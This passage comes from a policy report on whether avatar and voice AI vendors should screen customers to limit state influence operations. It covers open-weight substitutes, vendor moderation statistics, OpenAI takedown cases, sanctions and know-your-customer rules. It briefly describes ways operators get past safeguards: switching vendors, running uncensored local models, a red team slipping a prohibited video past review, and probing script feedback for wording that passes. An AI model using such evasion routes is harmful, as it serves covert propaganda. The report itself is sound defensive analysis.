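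Deleting customer records quickly limits what a thief can take, but it also leaves less for investigators and makes banned customers harder to recognise. A vendor could compromise by keeping an organisation's registration details, which are often public anyway, and deleting the supporting personal documents. That would work well for Connectas but would help a freelancer in Caracas less, because the freelancer has no organisation to list.

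## What would operators use if vendors refused them?

Refusing an operator stops a campaign only if the operator can't get a similar video elsewhere. The alternatives are a vendor with weaker checks, a supplier in the operator's own country, an open-weight model on the operator's own machine, or a person who reads the script. Switching to any of these is called displacement.

| Alternative | Quality in 2026 | Cost | Skill needed |
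|---|---|---|---|
| Another vendor | About the same | Another subscription, often under $30 a month | None beyond what the operator already has |
| A domestic supplier | In China, as good or better; in Russia, less clear | Unknown for state customers | Little |
| An open-weight model | Close to commercial tools and ahead on some measures | A rented or purchased graphics processor | Installing software and fixing its errors |
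| A human presenter | Natural, but slower to produce | Anything from a script reader's fee to $100,000 a video | Hiring, filming and keeping a secret |

### A vendor with weaker checks

An operator's easiest option is to open an account with a competitor, which takes only a new login and another monthly plan. In a test by the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, several of Synthesia's rivals generated the political propaganda that Synthesia blocked.

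The operator may not lose any quality either. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) compares HeyGen's voice cloning with that of three competitors in listening tests. It found no significant difference in naturalness between HeyGen's main cloning mode and ElevenLabs' v4. On similarity to the original speaker, that mode won 43% of the decided votes against v4, and a second mode won 63%. HeyGen was testing its own product, but the results suggest that a customer banned by either company could switch to the other without listeners noticing much difference.

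A single careful vendor therefore mainly protects its own reputation. Switching vendors would become less useful to operators if most vendors made the same checks, but the other three alternatives would remain.

### A supplier at home

Operators' access to domestic AI tools depends on their country. Hanhijärvi (2026) contrasts Russia with China in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE). Russia-linked actors rely on AI tools from the open market and can't devote significant resources to building their own. China-linked actors can also use domestic tools to gather data, support their operations and tailor content to individuals.

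China-linked actors still use Western tools, including OpenAI's, alongside domestic alternatives. They may find the Western tools better, or more convenient for writing in English.

Chinese avatar tools are a strong alternative to Western ones. The pro-China network Shadow Play had already used a Sogou avatar by 2023. *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026), by the LongCat Team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, compares six avatar models. Human judges ranked OmniHuman-2.0, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, first and HeyGen fourth. A Chinese operator refused by a Western vendor might therefore get a better avatar by switching. Chinese law probably wouldn't prevent this, since Hanhijärvi notes that China's rules against AI-generated disinformation leave the government room to aim misleading content at other countries.

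Some Chinese companies may sell complete influence operations. The best-known example is GoLaxy. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its internal files, collected in Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents*. The files describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, for spreading tailored messages on social media. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* reports that GoLaxy uses systems such as DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. If so, a ban by OpenAI would hardly affect it.

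The files are much better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what it did. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes part of them as pitch materials, apparently written for the academy's leaders. In these, GoLaxy claims to have identified about 3,000 key people among 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users. A company seeking money has an incentive to make such a system sound finished.

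Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) says only that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, while Hanhijärvi writes more firmly that the documents revealed China's use of the technology against both territories. The Record describes work in the United States as a possibility. GoLaxy denies any affiliation with a government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025), and Defense One noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign as sophisticated as the one GoLaxy described.

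These accounts are also mostly about profiling people and writing posts aimed at them, so they don't help much in judging whether GoLaxy could replace an avatar vendor. But other contractors are available. German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* uses procurement records and company websites to trace a Chinese industry that grew out of monitoring domestic public opinion and has ties to military and intelligence units.

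Russia's position has improved since Hanhijärvi stopped collecting data in September 2025. In October 2026 the developers of Kandinsky, the AI model family of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, released an avatar model that anyone, including Russian operators, can download for free.

### A model on the operator's own machine

Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026) describes a new model that needs one photograph, a recording of speech and a short text prompt. The photograph could show anyone, since no vendor checks for consent. About a quarter of the training clips are in Russian and just over half are in English.

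Kandinsky's developers asked experienced raters to compare its videos blind with those of rival systems, including HeyGen's Avatar IV. On 80 Russian-language examples, the raters preferred Kandinsky's lip sync in 54% to 62% of judgments, depending on the rival, and the rival's in 4% to 15%. On about 140 examples in many languages, Kandinsky still led on lip movement, but HeyGen did better on picture quality, natural motion, mouths and teeth, and keeping the face recognisable. HeyGen therefore still had advantages for a Russian operator targeting foreigners.

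Meituan's own model, LongCat, is also open and did better against HeyGen, winning 72.2% of the votes in a direct comparison, with ties counted as half a win. But the version of HeyGen may have differed from the one compared with Kandinsky. Experts watching at half speed also found lip movements that didn't match the speech in 82.5% of LongCat's videos. A viewer scrolling on a phone would miss many of these errors, and neither test measured whether ordinary viewers believed the presenter was real.

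Running such a model costs more than a basic subscription, but the difference is small for a state. Kandinsky makes video in five-second clips. On one H100, a powerful graphics processor built for AI, the faster version of the larger model takes 675 seconds per clip in high definition, so a three-minute bulletin of 36 clips would take 6 hours and 45 minutes. The small model at lower resolution takes 43 seconds per clip, or about 26 minutes for the bulletin.

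If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, an assumed price, the high-definition bulletin costs about $20 and the cheaper one about $1.30. Operation Undercut, the Russian campaign of short videos, produced roughly one new script per working day. Even if every script became a three-minute video, one H100 could keep up, at about $425 a month in high definition or $27 in the cheaper format. A cloud company renting out the processor could run its own checks on the operator, who could avoid them by buying the hardware.

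Voices need much less computing power. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 speech system configurations using 785,679 human ratings. Kokoro-82M, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, came first for staying natural and consistent over long recordings, just ahead of the commercial vendor Cartesia. Google's Gemini models were best at acting and expressing emotion, but narrating one of Shadow Play's video essays requires a steady voice far more than acting ability. The raters heard default voices, so the ranking doesn't cover how well each system copies a particular person's voice.

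Operators who want to clone a voice have many models to choose from. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) compares one open voice-cloning model with about a dozen others. Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, tested its voice system by cloning well-known speakers in nine languages. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that the system won 68.4% of comparisons with ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5, ranging from 49.4% in Dutch to 87.8% in Spanish. It was about level with the more expressive ElevenLabs v3 in a test of ready-made voices.

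In another result that favours the vendor, *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) found that listeners preferred ElevenLabs to the open Chroma model for naturalness by 57.2% to 24.4%, though the two were nearly even on similarity to the speaker. ElevenLabs has since released v4, which neither Mistral nor FlashLabs tested, so its current lead could be larger. Listeners also preferred ElevenLabs' synthetic speech to the genuine recording in 46 of 50 comparisons. They evidently chose the more polished voice, which isn't always the one most likely to fool them.

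The skill required is probably a bigger obstacle than the price. Kandinsky's developers published their code and made it work with a widely used software library, but someone still has to install it, pair it with a voice model and work out what went wrong when a video fails. A small marketing firm might not have anyone who can do this, but a contractor that already runs hundreds of websites almost certainly does.

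### People who read scripts

Propagandists hired human presenters before they used avatars, as the operation in Pakistan did in 2021. A human presenter's lips move naturally, and a presenter with a following also brings an audience, as Tenet Media's commentators did. Hanhijärvi describes a similar practice in China, where agencies under Communist Party control direct what influencers post about Xinjiang and Tibet.

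An unknown script reader would cost far less than a Tenet commentator, but production would be slower than with AI. Undercut's AI voiceovers came in six languages, and replacing them would take several human narrators for every script. Native speakers wouldn't have the Russian accents heard in some of Undercut's videos, but each new presenter could be recognised or talk to a journalist.

### Operators who have already moved

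The clearest published case of an operator moving to avoid being blocked is the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow, which the United States sanctioned in December 2024. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, Russian military intelligence (the GRU) directed the centre, which built its own server for AI tools "to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block their activity". The GRU helped pay for the server, the rent of the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 fake news websites. The announcement doesn't include the underlying evidence.

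Later findings support part of this account. CopyCop, also called Storm-1516, is a network of fake news sites. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs it with support from the centre and the GRU. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concluded that the network was probably writing its articles with uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta. During an interview on French television, Dougan's screen showed a program for running such models locally. Investigators also found a login page for a chatbot on a server linked to him.

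Dougan had another reason to move. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased and that there was no very good model for amplifying Russian news. Even a vendor that didn't check customers' identities could have lost him because its model wouldn't write what he wanted.

The local models were worse in some ways than what they replaced. Removing a model's restrictions can make it follow instructions less reliably. One article on a fake American news site opened with output from the model saying that it couldn't visit external websites and would rewrite the text from its existing knowledge. Recorded Future thinks the local models make such mistakes more likely, and the mistakes help investigators recognise the network's sites.

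They didn't stop the network from growing. CopyCop set up more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. Recorded Future says the network's stories routinely reached Category 3 or 4 on the Breakout Scale, though other researchers consider its impact low. Recorded Future attributes much of the spread to sympathetic influencers, who can share an article just as easily if it is clumsy.

Both cases mainly concern text and web hosting. CopyCop also spreads deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers, but Recorded Future doesn't identify the tools used to make them. Neither case shows an avatar or voice customer switching to an open-weight model after a ban. But they show that a Russian operation had the money and skill to run its own AI server by 2024, before the open avatar models described above existed.

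### How much would screening achieve?

A simple estimate multiplies two shares:

net reduction = share of operators blocked × share of blocked operators who find no equal substitute

Suppose vendors block 50% of operators and 30% of those find no equal substitute. Out of 100 operators, 50 keep their accounts, 35 lose them but find an equal substitute, and 15 are left without one, so the reduction is 15% (0.5 × 0.3).

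Nobody has measured either share, so 15% is only an example, but the formula is still useful for comparing policies. If open models improve until only 10% of blocked operators lack an equal substitute, the reduction falls to 5%. Even if vendors then raised the share they block from 50% to 80%, the reduction would be only 8%.

The formula leaves out delay. If each of the 35 operators who switch loses one month of work a year, that removes about another 3% of all activity, for a total of 18%. The lost month would matter more if it came just before an election.

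It also counts an operator with a worse tool as having stopped. If the other 15 keep working at half their former output, they account for a reduction of 7.5%, not 15%. Lower quality may not hurt them much, since Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that many operators already put quantity first. Higher costs would mostly discourage small contractors, and the operators without a good substitute are probably the least capable. Screening could therefore reduce the number of operations by 15% and their combined reach by much less.

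Driving operators to other tools can make attribution easier or harder. A homemade system produces mistakes like CopyCop's and needs servers that investigators can find. But once an operator leaves a vendor, the vendor no longer sees the operator's new scripts, payments and login records. OpenAI could describe the Stop News operation in detail only because the operators had typed their instructions into ChatGPT. ElevenLabs' classifier and account tracing would not help with a voice generated by Kokoro.

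### What would show that commercial tools are still better?

The best evidence that operators lack an equally good substitute would be that they go to some trouble to keep using a vendor's product. There is already some evidence of this kind for chatbots. The operators of Stop News returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed them in 2024, and other Russian operators were using VPNs to reach it in 2026, when free language models were easy to get. They presumably thought ChatGPT was worth the risk. Avatar and voice vendors could publish similar evidence by reporting how many banned operators come back and how much effort they put into getting in. A black market in verified vendor accounts would also be evidence, because nobody would pay much for an account if a free model worked as well.

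Researchers could also test quality more fairly by giving the same scripts to people with ordinary office skills, some using current versions of HeyGen and ElevenLabs and others using open models. They would record how long each video took and what it cost, then ask viewers in the target country whether the presenter was real. The developers' own tests compare finished videos, so they leave out the hours an operator might spend getting an open model to work.

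Researchers could also compare the avatars in known campaigns before and after October 2024, when Synthesia restricted political videos. Losing access probably hurt the campaigns that had used Synthesia if they switched to worse avatars or went months without any, but not if they soon found equally good ones at another company.

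## What can a vendor learn by watching accounts after sign-up?

An operator who passes every check at sign-up still leaves evidence when using the account. Banks look for similar evidence in payments. Their software compares payments with general rules and with the customer's own history. It raises an alert if, for example, a customer repeatedly deposits slightly less cash than the amount a bank must report, or money leaves an account the day it arrives. An analyst closes most alerts as harmless and reports the rest to the financial intelligence unit. The method misses any payments the software doesn't examine, which at TD Bank totaled $18.3 trillion.

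An AI company can look at what a customer requests and whether the customer writes instructions in one language but wants the results in another. It can link accounts that share a device, a payment card or a piece of text. It can search the internet for the material it generated and see who posted it.

| Signal | Bank | Chatbot provider | Avatar or voice vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Amounts, dates, the other party and perhaps a short note | Instructions, pasted documents and drafts | Scripts, uploaded recordings and the finished video |
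| Language | Of little use | Language of the instructions and of the result | Often only the language of the final script |
| Links between accounts | Shared addresses and devices, and payments between customers | Shared devices, connections and text | The same, plus repeated faces and voices |
| Payment data | The customer's transactions at that bank | Card details on paid plans | Card details on paid plans, often nothing for a free video |
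| What happens next | Nothing after the money reaches another bank | Only what it can find online | Only what it can find online |

Payment data can expose one person behind many accounts. According to sysdesign-wiki's *ElevenLabs*, the payment company Stripe said in May 2026 that its fraud software had helped ElevenLabs block 2,000 users a day from abusing the free plan. Those users wanted free credits, but a contractor who opened a new account after every ban might leave similar traces. The method is weaker when the vendor doesn't ask for a card, as with the free trial of HeyGen's newest avatar.

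The two best-documented examples of monitoring come from OpenAI, so they apply to avatar and voice vendors only by analogy.

### Six strangers with one author

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users typed mostly in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of the posts appeared under Rybar's name.

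One user also asked for batches of short English comments. OpenAI's investigators found exactly the same wording on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar. In one case, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and six X accounts posted six of them. The most popular got more than 150,000 views and the least popular got 57, probably because the first came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the second from one with 827.

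These matches are much stronger evidence than the Russian prompts. A translator or an exiled newsroom might also regularly write prompts in Russian and ask for English text, but six apparently unrelated people wouldn't normally post that text as their own. The matches don't prove that the ChatGPT user controlled the six accounts, and OpenAI couldn't confirm how the text reached them.

The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including running X and Telegram accounts, and to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious plan had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals.

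OpenAI banned the set of accounts but didn't publish how many there were. Its account of the case never mentions identity papers.

### Operators who uploaded their own reports

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a second case, the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. The operators, who were probably in China, wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on access from China. They asked it for comments, in the voices of ordinary Americans, complaining that data centres were raising electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the comments beside links to genuine news stories.

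The operators also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports on building believable Facebook personas, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice they were coordinated. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments in China. A company registration might have identified the employer but wouldn't have listed its clients.

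OpenAI banned this cluster too, again without mentioning identity papers. The campaign doesn't appear to have gained much genuine engagement.

An avatar vendor would rarely get evidence this good, because it may receive only a finished script, as with Stop News. The main exception is a vendor whose tool turns an uploaded document into a video, as Synthesia's does, because a careless contractor might upload the client's brief.

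### One campaign, several suppliers

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that operators were increasingly combining several companies' models. The operators of Stop News had returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed them. They split a Russian script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each, apparently for another company's model. OpenAI saw the whole script but couldn't confirm which service made the video. The video company might have seen only separate requests for a few seconds of footage.

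Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of state influence operations, told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how operators use any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

Many of the requests also look innocent on their own. OpenAI puts translation and website building in a "gray zone" and looks for patterns across an account instead of judging single prompts. An avatar vendor needs that approach even more, because it may see only one calm bulletin from a campaign on any given day.

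A provider can sometimes learn more by leaving a suspicious account open. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a progress report, clearly on the same campaign, and asked for help with the wording. The refusal hadn't stopped the campaign, but OpenAI learned from the report which hashtags it was using. In another report, the user claimed that 300 operators were working in one province.

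OpenAI later banned the account. An avatar vendor would find it harder to delay a ban, because it would have to either keep producing the propaganda or reject so many scripts that the operator left.

### Reading the script first

Most of the effort that avatar vendors describe publicly goes into checking individual scripts. Synthesia's software assesses every script before generating any video, and difficult cases go to human reviewers. *Why we're partnering with Cinder* (Voica, 2026) reports that the automated system reviewed about 11.6 million items in 2025 and removed 841,957, or 7.3%, up from 4.8% in 2024.

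Human reviewers removed another 70,272 items, about half as many as the year before. They reviewed either 382,792 or 441,086 items in 2025 (Voica gives both totals), down from nearly 793,000 in 2024. Voica presents this drop as progress because the software now handles the obvious cases. But if the software doesn't flag mild, polarising scripts like those Synthesia missed in 2023, human reviewers may now see fewer of them.

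Synthesia closed 787 accounts for repeated violations in 2025, about one for every 1,160 items removed. Most of the removed items were presumably honest mistakes or isolated lapses, so the ratio alone doesn't show that Synthesia is lenient. Customers won about 31% of their 12,450 appeals, up from 21.5% in 2024. Synthesia hasn't published the most relevant figure, which is how many of the closed accounts belonged to influence operations.

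Synthesia now also gives customers feedback on a script before they generate the video, according to the company's *Ensure Trust & Safety*. An operator could use this feedback to find wording that passes. But if Synthesia keeps the rejected drafts, an investigator could see that a customer had repeatedly softened the same accusation, which the final script alone would not show.

The Belgian broadcaster RTBF's test, in which Synthesia blocked propaganda that several rivals produced, is not the only sign that script review varies greatly between companies:

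- In 2024 TikTok mistakenly released an internal version of its avatar tool without such safeguards. Roth, in *TikTok’s AI tool accidentally let you put Hitler’s words*, describes how its avatars, modelled on paid actors, would read out anything.
- The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tried 50 prompts on four video models in 2025, including one from the talking-character company Hedra. It got hateful videos at least 40% of the time, according to JNS.

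Synthesia has also paid outsiders to test its review. It reports that its system caught every attempt by one team, Risky Business Solutions, to make polarising news-like videos or promote dubious cryptocurrencies. *Crooks are hijacking AI avatars to use for cybercrime* describes a hired team that got one prohibited video through. The software had flagged the video, but a human moderator approved it by mistake.

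Image generators are no more consistent. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok allowed almost anything, Sora very little, and ChatGPT's image generator about half. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) found that three image platforms took fundamentally different approaches to political prompts.

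Nearly all these tests used single requests that were openly offensive or political. None measured whether a vendor would notice a customer who submitted forty harmless-looking scripts for six news outlets that didn't exist. A vendor can catch that customer only if someone looks at the whole account.

### From a published clip back to an account

Avatar vendors can search for their own output online, as OpenAI does. Synthesia also does this to check for misuse by customers, according to *Crooks are hijacking AI avatars to use for cybercrime*. The company can recognise its stock avatars by sight, but custom ones are harder to spot.

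Labels on social media are little help to a vendor. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took real influencers' videos, redrew their lips with AI and gave them new voices. Between August and early November 2026, the network posted 3,201 videos, mostly about Canada and its trade war with the United States, and got 22.1 million plays. TikTok's AI label appeared on only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage. Nobody has established who runs the network, though a few accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China.

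One account made six videos from the same clip of a creator named Andrei Jikh. In one, the imitation of Jikh says that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another it says that Canada is building a future beyond the United States. Either script on its own might pass review as ordinary commentary. If the operators used a commercial lip-sync service, its vendor could have noticed them repeatedly submitting the same face with contradictory political scripts.

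Voice vendors can test a clip with a classifier that recognises their own audio, such as the one ElevenLabs has. Investigators tried this in the Operation Undercut case. New models can make a classifier out of date. The public version of ElevenLabs' classifier does not consistently recognise audio from the company's v3 model, according to Plushcap's *Free AI Voice Detector*, a summary of the company's own description. ElevenLabs has since released v4.

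A vendor can also trace a clip to an account, as ElevenLabs does. One simple way would be to transcribe the clip and search stored scripts for the same words. Compression and background music, which weaken a classifier, would matter much less if the words were audible. But the vendor would have to keep every customer's scripts, including those of journalists in danger.

### Would a passport add anything?

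OpenAI exposed the groups in the Rybar and Data Center Bandwagon cases through their conduct. Monitoring can also catch customers whose identity documents are genuine, such as a front organisation's unsuspecting employee, and it doesn't require honest customers to hand over a passport. Some people might therefore conclude that identity checks are unnecessary.

But OpenAI's reports describe only operators who opened accounts and were caught. An operator who gave up when asked for a passport would not appear in them. The two cases show that monitoring can work without identity documents, but they don't rule out that requiring documents would also have helped.

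Monitoring also catches misuse late. By the time OpenAI matched the Rybar tweets, one already had more than 150,000 views. Banning an account with no verified owner may delay the operator by only a few minutes. Synthesia directly blocks content from repeat offenders it has banned, but only if it recognises them.

Sign-up details can also connect activity in different places. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI describes hackers, probably working for Chinese intelligence, who had registered at least one ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. That address helped investigators even though nobody had verified it. A verified name or company number would be much harder to replace, and two vendors that held the same one could recognise the same customer.

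In 2023, users of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs to clone celebrities' voices and make racist recordings. The company could already trace any recording to an account, but it still considered asking for payment information or "full ID identification" before letting anyone clone a voice, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*. It now requires billing details, which are less trouble for honest customers to provide than a passport but give investigators less information.

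Even if a vendor verifies every customer's identity, a contractor with fifteen employees can open accounts with fifteen real passports, and banning one employee leaves fourteen others. The vendor can ban the whole company only if it knows that the employees work together, which it would probably learn from monitoring their accounts.

The cheapest combination is probably to monitor everyone and verify only the customers whose conduct looks suspicious. In the earlier example of a vendor with a million customers, checking every passport at $1.50 each cost $1.5 million. Checking only the 10,010 flagged customers would cost about $15,000. Some operators would abandon their accounts when asked for a passport, and the vendor would have a verified name for some of the others. Dissidents would still be at risk, because many of them would be flagged.

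### Warning the next vendor

Each supplier sees only part of a campaign, so a warning from one can be more useful to another than an extra check of its own. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed an operation called "No Bell". The user, probably in Russia, wrote articles for African news sites with ChatGPT, and many appeared under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who doesn't seem to exist. The user also asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Meta could see the Facebook pages, OpenAI could see the drafts, and Google could perhaps see the images.

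These exchanges depend on goodwill and personal contacts. OpenAI often passes technical details to "industry partners", but it doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether they include any avatar or voice vendors. AI companies also have no common office to report to, as banks do with a financial intelligence unit. ElevenLabs will report illegal content to the authorities in appropriate cases, but secretly sponsored political commentary is often legal.

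Privacy law limits what companies can share. European data protection law requires a legal basis for passing on personal data, limits the data shared to what is necessary, and gives extra protection to information that reveals political opinions, which would include a list of people suspected of making political videos. In the United States, banks can warn each other about suspected money laundering with some protection from lawsuits, but AI vendors have no equivalent arrangement designed for suspected propaganda.

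Vendors could reduce the exposure by comparing scrambled versions of email addresses or card numbers, so that each learns only which customers they have in common. This isn't fully anonymous, since anyone with a list of likely addresses can scramble them the same way and look for matches.

A shared warning can also spread a mistake, as Alida, the retired woman in Maryland, found when no other bank would take her. Vendors could avoid some of this harm by examining an account after a warning, as OpenAI did with Meta's lead, instead of closing it automatically.

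The least intrusive warning contains no customer data. A public report can include the names of fake outlets, the text of posts and pictures of a synthetic presenter, and any vendor can search its own records for them. For example, OpenAI's report on Stop News included screenshots of the campaign's AI newsreader. Whichever company supplied the presenter could have recognised its own work, but the newsreader had been on TikTok since at least January 2025 and the report came out only in October.

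## What does the law require, and what could a screening duty look like?

None of the American, British or EU laws described below requires an avatar or voice vendor to check its customers as thoroughly as a bank must. Sanctions law comes closest, because it forbids vendors from serving certain named propaganda firms.

### Customers a vendor may not serve

Without a licence or an exemption, American companies may not provide goods or services to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the sanctioned Moscow organisation with its own AI server, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The ban includes services for the centre's benefit, so a vendor could break it by selling a subscription to a go-between.

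The sanctions also cover any company in which sanctioned people or organisations together own at least 50%, even if the company isn't on the list. If one sanctioned person owns 30% of a video agency and another owns 25%, American vendors may not serve the agency, but searching the list for its name would find nothing. To obey the rule reliably, a vendor would have to know who owns its business customers.

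British and EU sanctions work mainly by freezing assets. A vendor must not handle a sanctioned firm's money, so accepting a subscription payment would normally break the law. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, the company behind Operation Undercut, in 2023, and the United States and Britain followed in 2024. British and EU freezes also cover companies that a sanctioned person controls but does not own, which could matter for a front organisation that has no shareholders.

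American and British authorities can fine a vendor that didn't know it was serving a sanctioned customer, but EU law protects a vendor that neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect it. The risk of a fine is a good reason to search sanctions lists, even though a search would catch few people running influence operations.

### Identity rules in China and labels in Europe

China requires identity checks under its rules on "deep synthesis", which cover synthetic voices and faces and took effect in January 2023. Providers must verify each user's real identity with a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service. They may not let unverified users publish content through their services.

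Chinese phone numbers are registered to named people, so the check is quick and cheap. The check also helps the government find out who made a video it dislikes, but it would hardly hinder a contractor working for that government. The technology company that OpenAI suspected of running the Data Center Bandwagon campaign for provincial authorities could have used its real registration code, and a Chinese vendor would have had no reason to turn the company away.

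The EU's AI Act requires synthetic media to be labelled rather than customers to be screened. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio and video so that software can recognise it. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act set August 2026 as the start date, though the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

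Neither duty requires a vendor to ask who its customer is. An operator hiding a sponsor is unlikely to volunteer a disclosure, and an invented newsreader may not count as a deepfake, because the Act's definition covers content that resembles existing people, places or events. The hidden mark is more useful because the vendor adds it whether or not the customer is honest. But it would not distinguish a propagandist's newsreader from La Chama and El Pana, the presenters who protected Venezuelan journalists.

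### The American cloud rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rented American servers, abandoned them after an attack and quickly rented others, sometimes through foreign resellers that might not have recorded the hackers' identities. An operator who opens a new avatar account after every ban is using much the same tactic.

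*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), from AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, would have required cloud companies to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. For a business, they would also have needed the name of anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. They would have had to verify these identities before opening the account, even for a free trial, and keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

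Avatar vendors would probably have been exempt, because the rule applied to services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", and avatar customers use the vendor's own software. When Commerce asked for early comments in 2021, some respondents wanted a narrow definition so that the rule wouldn't affect companies selling ordinary online software.

If the rule had been extended to avatar vendors, a provider could have stopped checking once it established that a customer and all its owners were "U.S. persons", a category that included American companies and anyone located in the United States. Tenet Media, the Tennessee company that RT allegedly funded, would probably have been exempt. A researcher in Lima working unwittingly for a Russian front would have had to prove her identity but would have passed the check.

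Commerce doesn't seem to have finished the rule. Its agenda listed the rule at the final stage in December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The same outlet's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) doesn't include the rule in its highlights of the next agenda. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a selective summary of a later agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, doesn't mention the rule either, even among long-term or withdrawn rules.

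The rule rested on two presidential orders, from 2021 and 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the parts on foreign resellers and AI training. The 2021 order called for the identity checks and depends on a national emergency over cyberattacks. The president extended that emergency in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026), so Commerce could still revive the checks.

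American policymakers have since concentrated on keeping advanced computing power from rival countries. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A draft bill from the same month, *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies* (2026), would revive identity checks for foreign cloud customers to find out whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in American data centres.

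A new US Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by using data centres in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, much like Anthropic's ownership rule.

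Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100 processors. An operation the size of Undercut could make all its videos on one H100.

### A threshold made for a few buyers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed bank-style checks for the biggest users of computing power. The checks would apply to anyone using about as much computation as OpenAI needed to train GPT-4. That training cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud companies already track each customer's chip hours for billing, so they could see a customer approaching the threshold, perhaps with warnings at 50% and 80%, and finish the checks before the customer reached it.

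The cloud company would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, look them up in government registers and ask what the computing power was for. It would then watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. It would also report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because their funding was unclear or they had strong links to a country of concern.

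The high threshold keeps the checks practical. Egan and Heim expected only a handful of projects to reach it and most other customers to fall far below. A purchase that large usually involves a sales team, which has time to ask questions. Banks reportedly spend an average of $2,598 reviewing a corporate client. A check at that price would add about 0.005% to a $50 million bill, but it would cost as much as 11 years of a $19-a-month avatar plan.

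A threshold based on volume would also flag the wrong avatar customers, because an ordinary corporate customer such as Mondelēz makes far more videos than Operation Undercut did. Training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power, but an influence operation can reach a large audience with one video.

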